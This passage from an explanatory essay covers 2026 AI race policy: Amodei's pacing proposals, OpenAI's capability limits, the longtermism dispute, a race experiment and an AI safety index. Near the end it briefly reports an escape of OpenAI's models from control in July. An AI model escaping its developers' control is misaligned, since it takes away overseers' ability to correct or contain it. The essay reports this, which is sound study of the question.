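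Xiang had identified the weakest part of the plan. Chip controls make the second step safer, because a larger lead lets American companies slow down for longer. But they also make the third step harder, because they give China reason to see the slowdown as a way to keep it behind. Bauschard added that Chinese leaders might respond to a growing American lead by acting before it became permanent, perhaps against Taiwan. Some Americans had a similar complaint. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it.

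The two governments did agree on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later in September. Amodei later applauded it. The hotline could stop either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it would not slow AI development. The announcement also shows that chip controls had not ruled out all cooperation.

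### Amodei's second essay

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The law would allow the government to block a dangerous model's training, its use inside the company, or its release.

The speed limit is the most specific proposal. A company that developed a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. This would give people time to examine each model before it helped build the next. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait on its own and delay one run of pretraining, the first stage of training, by six weeks.

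Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. These are middle estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, but even the longest is well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted in September.

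Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long a slowdown has to last. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would need an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. He would have American companies resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

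Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely. If Anthropic stopped believing the last point, he says, it "would stop". This condition is loose because a company can believe that a safe method exists without having a plan of its own, and Hubinger had said that Anthropic lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anthropic had also dropped its earlier pledge to pause, which gave outsiders another reason to want a test that someone else could apply.

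### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal the same day. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they wanted developers to agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, much as in 2018 Brockman had wanted OpenAI to be "better red than dead."

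Their reason for limits goes beyond Amodei's. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they warn that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. On that view, a company cannot solve the problem through good safety research alone, so its claim to be more careful than a rival is a weaker justification for racing.

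A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already called for shared limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a single number for how well a model predicts text, which would make a limit easy to state. A lower score is better, and a model that gave each correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

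Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. The limit might therefore change how companies improve their models without slowing progress much.

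OpenAI's proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules were needed to keep cautious developers from falling behind. They said OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI also still saw a race between nations, writing that countries had a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

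### Whether a worried developer should stay

The essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), by CA23, gives arguments for and against Anthropic staying in the race. CA23 infers from the company's behaviour that it will race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and spend its lead on alignment research. After that, it would let AI improve itself rapidly and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single step that would make the world safe from other AI projects.

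CA23 offers six arguments in the strategy's favour:

- Lasting safety is very hard to achieve, and few other plans are worked out all the way to the end.
- If the risk of misaligned AI turns out to be negligible, the strategy might be the best one.
- People today are not very moral, which might justify Anthropic in gathering power.
- Anthropic's current models are plainly better aligned in ordinary use than OpenAI's.
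- Commercial success brings influence over policy.
- Anthropic has probably made some competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been.

The last two arguments are the most convincing, because they depend on things that have already happened. Amodei's two essays had an effect that the same words from a small research institute would not have had. The argument about morality could justify almost any company seizing power, and OpenAI's founders had feared this kind of reasoning in Hassabis and then in Musk.

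CA23 nevertheless considers the strategy deeply flawed. Its first objection is that Anthropic seems likely to have less than a month's lead when it reaches the point where it plans to pause. OpenAI had matched Anthropic's newest model in eight days that November. Bostrom's plan to develop AGI quickly and pause later has the same weakness.

In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander proposes that if a global pause proves impossible, the companies that take alignment seriously should stop together for as long as they are jointly ahead of the rest. He opposes the view that each such company must stop alone and that its worried employees must quit, because that view offers no plan for what to do if everyone else carries on.

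Geoffrey Irving replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a company could stop work on more capable models on its own and resume if no others followed. In the meantime, it would move the staff doing that work to alignment and products. Irving concedes that companies seldom act on evidence as ambiguous as a competitor's response to a pause.

Irving's proposal would also help a company estimate q, the chance in the sprint formula that a rival would build the technology anyway. A company that never stops can't observe q, but a conditional pause of a few weeks would provide some evidence about it. The evidence would be poor if the pause was too short for rivals to change their plans, and better if the company announced in advance how long it would wait. The company would learn more about its American competitors than about China.

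Amodei's second essay also gives a reason to try slowing down, because he says that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic does not need to be in front to set an example. If so, falling a few months behind would reduce Anthropic's influence but not eliminate it.

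### Rotblat's decision and theirs

In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), former Anthropic employee Ivan Vendrov writes from near the Trinity site that nobody can understand the company without imagining the Los Alamos physicists just after the test. Those physicists had stayed to finish the bomb, while Joseph Rotblat had left more than six months before the test. Coxon's choice is closer to Rotblat's than Amodei's is.

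| | Rotblat, 1944 | Coxon, 2026 | Amodei, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Germany had no bomb project | Rapid progress, and companies acting irresponsibly | AI speeding up AI research, and the Hugging Face incident |
| Belief about the rival | Gone | Companies are racing one another | China must not lead |
| View of the project | No longer needed | A gamble with people's lives | Safe if it goes more slowly |
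| Decision | Left | Left | Stayed and proposed a joint slowdown |
| Public explanation | Forbidden | Read by millions | Published essays |

Rotblat left the Manhattan Project because of what he learned about Germany. Niels Bohr had warned him of an arms race, but nothing he learned about the American bomb itself made him leave. In 2026 the new evidence was about the developers' own AI systems. Amodei had become more confident that powerful AI is near, and he still believed that China might build it first and would misuse it. The new evidence cast doubt on the last premise, that joining the race does not add more danger than it removes. Coxon rejected that premise, while Amodei seems to think it is false if developers race at full speed but true if they slow down.

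A builder that becomes less confident that it can control AI doesn't necessarily have a reason to leave the race. In the earlier example, the risk of catastrophe was 10% if the builder went ahead, 20% if the rival built instead, and 2% if neither did. Suppose the builder discovers that AI is harder to control than anyone thought, and raises its own risk to 20% and the rival's to 30%. If the rival has an 80% chance of building anyway, the risk from abstaining is 24.4%, so the builder should still stay, even though its project is twice as dangerous as it had believed. If the builder's risk rises to 20% and the rival's stays at 20%, the builder should leave however likely the rival is to build.

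Amodei treats the Hugging Face incident as a warning about every company, which raises both figures and keeps him in the race. Coxon thought Anthropic was not acting responsibly either, which removes much of the gap between the two figures. Amodei suggested in a television interview that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, but Coxon disavowed this almost immediately (So8res, 2026, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*).

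A joint slowdown is attractive on these numbers because it adds an option that the formula leaves out. If a slowdown brought the builder's risk back down to 10%, it would be better than racing at 20% or abstaining at 24.4%. Rotblat was one physicist among hundreds and could only stay on the bomb project or leave. Amodei runs a company, so his position is closer to that of General Groves, who could have slowed the project when the German threat faded but chose not to.

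So8res argues that people who take it upon themselves to build superintelligence have an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, Amodei had done more by December 2026 than Groves did, since he had asked for laws that would bind his own company. Anthropic had made much smaller sacrifices without waiting for others: a 14-day wait, a six-week delay to one training run, and the loss of some privacy.

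## The dispute over longtermism's part, 2022–2026

Altman, Amodei and Coxon all explained the AGI race by pointing to what competitors might do. Critics outside the companies say instead that a set of ideas about humanity's far future first made people want AGI, and then gave them an excuse for the harm they did in building it.

### The charge

The fullest version of this charge comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined it while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics.

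In their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the ideas behind much of the pursuit of AGI descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They think that tradition's racism, sexism and other prejudices remain widespread among people who want to build AGI. They say this leads to systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while developers talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because people can work out safety procedures for those.

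Torres (2022), in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, describes a secular religion that seems to address humanity's deepest problems but "actually justifies pursuing the social preferences of elites". The essay opens with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, who told CNBC in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario". A disaster can kill millions without being an existential risk, and Torres worries that people who think in these terms will neglect such disasters. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, notes that longtermists rank uncontrolled AI and engineered diseases as the most probable existential risks.

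The charge combines three claims that need different evidence:

- Longtermists drew talented people and money to AGI.
- Longtermism gives its followers a licence to harm people now for the sake of the future.
- Longtermism causes builders to cut corners on safety.

The claim about talent and money is well supported for Anthropic, which depended on longtermist donors and recruits, but much less so for DeepMind and OpenAI. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page introducing the paper, itself begins by saying that "Big tech companies are throwing money at" AGI, and those companies expect a profit. Gebru and Torres can reply that believers made AGI a respectable goal and investors followed. This is plausible for DeepMind, because Shane Legg wanted to build AGI long before there was much money in it.

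But Legg expected AGI in his own lifetime, and a person can hope for that without giving any weight to distant generations. The TESCREAL label covers both people who want machines to make them immortal soon and people who would accept a delay of millions of years to make extinction slightly less likely. Evidence that some of these movements encouraged the pursuit of AGI is therefore not evidence that longtermism did. The history of an idea is also weak evidence of why an executive shortened a particular test.

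### Whether the far future is needed

In April 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, advised effective altruists to stop presenting AI as a problem for people in the distant future. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He wrote that anyone under about 50 might be killed by it, along with everyone they knew, so even people who care nothing about the year 30,000 have reason enough to want drastic action. *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, published in the newsletter Slow Boring, likewise says that curbing existential risk "seems important even without big philosophy ideas".

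Alexander was giving advice on persuasion, not answering Torres, but his argument weakens the charge. If Alexander is right, alarm about AI is not evidence that someone is a longtermist. Longtermism may still have had an influence, because a person can have two sufficient reasons and mention only one.

Alexander also looked for cases in which counting future people would change the decision. Suppose a donor can either save a billion people from poverty for certain or get a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and a donor who counts only people now alive is indifferent. A longtermist prefers to prevent the war, because the war would also prevent all future generations from existing. Alexander thought real choices were almost never like this, since nobody can end a billion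 people's poverty with certainty.

William MacAskill replied to Alexander that any agreement between longtermists and other people was "a very fragile state of affairs". He warned that if advocates convince people who aren't longtermists that AI is important, some will notice how much they could gain from it personally, perhaps even digital immortality. They may consider the danger small by comparison and try to speed AI up, an attitude he called common in Silicon Valley. MacAskill is longtermism's best-known advocate and has an obvious interest in arguing that it discourages rushing to build AI, but Bostrom's calculations for people alive today also favoured more speed than his calculations for the far future.

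### How large stakes can excuse harm

Critics can reasonably reply to Alexander that even if the danger to people now alive is enough to make AI an emergency, counting future lives changes what one might do about it. Alexander valued a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse at 7,000 lives, which he thought good charities could save for about $30 million. If 100 trillion people will live in the future unless humanity goes extinct, the same chance is worth 100 million lives. Someone who only compares totals could then defend a policy that killed tens of millions of people in return for a reduction in risk too small to measure.

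Larger reductions in extinction risk seem to justify almost any means. A cut of a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth ten billion lives, more than are alive today.

Alexander doubted that anyone could reliably calculate probabilities as low as one in a million. That doubt is a good reason not to act on such estimates, but it may not restrain people who are very sure of their own judgement. Critics often mention the longtermist donor Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2023. His case shows that a longtermist can do serious harm, but it is much weaker evidence that longtermism was the reason, because most people who commit financial fraud are not longtermists.

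The licence also requires the belief that a good enough total outcome justifies harming people. MacAskill distinguishes longtermism from strong longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be *the* key moral priority. A person can hold either view and still think it wrong to kill or deceive anyone. Someone who ignores future people but compares total outcomes would value a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk at 80 million lives, which could also justify a great deal of harm. The argument therefore depends mostly on a willingness to trade lives, and longtermism increases the harm that someone with that willingness would accept.

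Large stakes are a poor reason to weaken a safeguard against extinction, however, because a shortcut that raises the risk by one in a million loses the same 100 million lives in expectation. A longtermist who compares totals would take the shortcut only if it reduced some other risk by more, for example by keeping a worse developer from winning.

### What psychologists have measured

If longtermism licenses harm, people who care more about future generations should be more willing to hurt people now. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that makes it possible to test this. It measures impartial concern for everyone's well-being separately from willingness to harm some people in order to help more. Earlier research had mostly measured willingness to harm, using dilemmas in which a person can sacrifice one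 life to save several.

Participants rate nine statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* used the scale and reproduces its wording. Five statements measure impartial concern, including one that people must sacrifice a leg if nothing else would save another person's life. Four measure willingness to harm, including one that it is acceptable to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds, and one that political oppression is acceptable for "a short, limited period" if only that would secure people's overall well-being. Agreeing with the statement about oppression is close to the attitude critics fear in a company that thinks it must control AGI for everyone's good.

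Kahane and colleagues found that impartial concern and willingness to do harm were independent among ordinary people. People who cared more about future generations had more impartial concern and were less willing to do harm. In a sample of moral philosophers, however, the two attitudes tended to go together. Caring about everyone doesn't usually make people more willing to do harm, but people who adopt utilitarianism as a theory may accept both parts of it.

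Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Caring for present and future generations alike*, reanalysed one existing study and ran five new preregistered ones, with 4,032 participants in all. They identified longtermists with a questionnaire about longtermist beliefs. Compared with the general population, longtermists placed more value on present as well as future generations, outsiders and nature, and were less inclined to dehumanise outsiders.

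These results count against the idea that concern for the far future reduces concern for people now. They are weaker evidence about longtermist donors and executives. A participant can value everyone highly on a questionnaire without giving anything up, but a donor who gives a million dollars to AI safety can't give the same million to famine relief.

Strong concern for distant generations is also fairly common. In eight studies with 6,866 participants, about 20% expressed high concern for future people that did not decline with distance in time, in some studies even for people living 10,000 years from now. If an AI company's staff resembled these participants, about one in five would share that concern, regardless of why they took the job. Finding some longtermists at a reckless company would therefore prove little about longtermism's part in its recklessness.

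Effective altruists are a better comparison for Anthropic's early staff. A survey of 226 effective altruists measured how strongly they favoured helping strangers as readily as people close to them, and how much they cared about helping effectively. They averaged 5.6 and 6.0 on scales that run to 7, while about 250 paid online workers averaged 4.4 on both. Among the effective altruists, 95% scored at least 4 on both scales, compared with 49% of the online workers. The scales do not measure whom people would be willing to hurt.

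On the Oxford scale, effective altruists show more impartial concern than other people and are more willing to accept harm for a greater good. They accept such harm more readily than another group of exceptional altruists who also show unusually high impartial concern. This is the best psychological evidence for the licence claim, but many effective altruists are not longtermists, and the movement may attract people who already think this way rather than change their views. Agreeing that torture could be justified in an extreme case is also very different from skipping a safety test.

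Mihailov (2021), in *Measuring Impartial Beneficence*, adds that the questions about impartial concern aren't specific to utilitarianism, because they also fit the ethics of Immanuel Kant, who forbade using people merely as a means. Someone with a high score may therefore still refuse to sacrifice an innocent person, however many lives are at stake.

None of these studies was designed to recruit people who build AI. A direct test would require asking staff at several companies about their ethics, salaries, forecasts and opinions of competitors, then finding out who had voted to shorten a safety test. Companies would have to open their records, and people with something to hide would be less likely to answer.

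### A race for two pounds

Experiments measure corner-cutting more directly because they record what people do. In the AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, online volunteers chose unsafe development 58% of the time after the opening round. They played for small sums. The winner's prize was 100 units (£2), which tied players shared. A winner who suffered a setback lost everything earned in the race.

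In each round, a player earned 1 unit if both players were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other 0.6. The table applies these rules to a race of nine rounds, the expected length, and gives one player's average earnings. The percentages are the risk of a setback for a winner who had been unsafe in every round.

| How the two players behave | 10% group | 60% group | 90% group |
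|---|---|---|---|
| Both are always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both are always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player is unsafe once, and the opponent never | 109 | 103 | 99 |

In the 90% group, two reckless players do far worse than two careful ones. But a player who is unsafe just once against a careful opponent takes the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of losing it. Players therefore gain by being slightly more reckless than their opponents. Anyone who wants the money has this incentive, and most of the participants' choices were unsafe, although nothing in the game concerned future generations.

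The volunteers were unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and about 56% of the time in the other two. This suggests that danger restrains people a little, but the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for nationality and other characteristics. The researchers had added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group.

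The evidence that players copy a reckless opponent is also weaker than the exploratory analysis suggested. In that analysis, an opponent's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. In the preregistered analysis, which allowed each pair its own general level of recklessness, it raised the odds by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

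Every participant also had an opponent. Without a group that worked alone for the same prize, the experiment can't show that competition made people more reckless than the prize alone would have. Researchers could add such a group cheaply. They could also measure players' concern for future generations before the race, and tell some players that an opponent's victory would take money from a charity. Then they could see whether players hurried for the prize, out of fear of the opponent's victory, or because of their ethics. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, helped fund the original experiment.

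### How the companies compare

The latest comparison of companies' safety practices suggests that those with longtermist roots are not the worst, although one might expect them to be if longtermism were the main cause of corner-cutting. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. The overall score is the average of the six area grades, with a B worth 3 points, a C worth 2 and an F worth 0.

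| Company | Link to longtermism | Overall score | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early funders and staff | 2.66 | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | Some early funding | 2.28 | C | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | An early investor worried about extinction | 2.01 | C | D | B− |
| Meta | None known | 1.32 | D− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | None known | 0.88 | C− | F | D |
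| Alibaba Cloud | None known | 0.87 | C− | F | D |
| xAI | Founder's sympathy | 0.65 | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | None known | 0.47 | D− | F | D− |
| Mistral | None known | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.32, compared with 0.77 for the five companies with no known link to longtermism. They took the top three places, which would happen only once in 84 times if the order were random. Musk's xAI came seventh. But the top three also have more money than most of the others and some of the world's most capable models, and they come from the United States and Britain, where journalists and campaigners watch them closely. With only nine companies, nobody can separate the effect of longtermism from the effects of these other factors.

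The scoring also rewards disclosure. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those gives credit for answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. The five companies that answered it took the top five places. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little, and that its graders had to assume companies' official reports were truthful.

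The gap between companies is smaller where the graders could rely more on results. In information sharing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the five companies without known links by about 2.0 grade points. In current harms, which includes test scores and a record of incidents, they lead by about 1.3, and Z.ai and Alibaba come close to OpenAI. The top four would keep their order if the index left out information sharing, so disclosure doesn't explain the whole ranking. But the graders relied mainly on public documents in the other areas too.

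Some of the graders share the leading companies' concerns. David Krueger initiated a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed. Tallinn co-founded the institute. One of the index's six areas is existential safety, which the institute says leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address. Companies also get credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. A company whose founders worry about extinction is more likely to have published something on these subjects than one whose founders worry about jobs or discrimination. Even so, the graders gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety, and they criticised Anthropic's military work.

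A company can also earn a high grade while cutting corners, because it can lower its own standards and still be more careful than the others. Anthropic came first less than five months after removing its pledge to pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the graders found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar commitments. Meta's retreat is evidence that companies without longtermist roots can also back away from their promises.

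Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the graders, said on the Future of Life Institute's web page that companies had backed away from earlier commitments as the "capabilities race" became "more extreme". He mentioned competition but not anyone's ethics. The graders saw no evidence from after 3 June, so their scores do not reflect the escape of OpenAI's models in July or the company's two-week pause in August.
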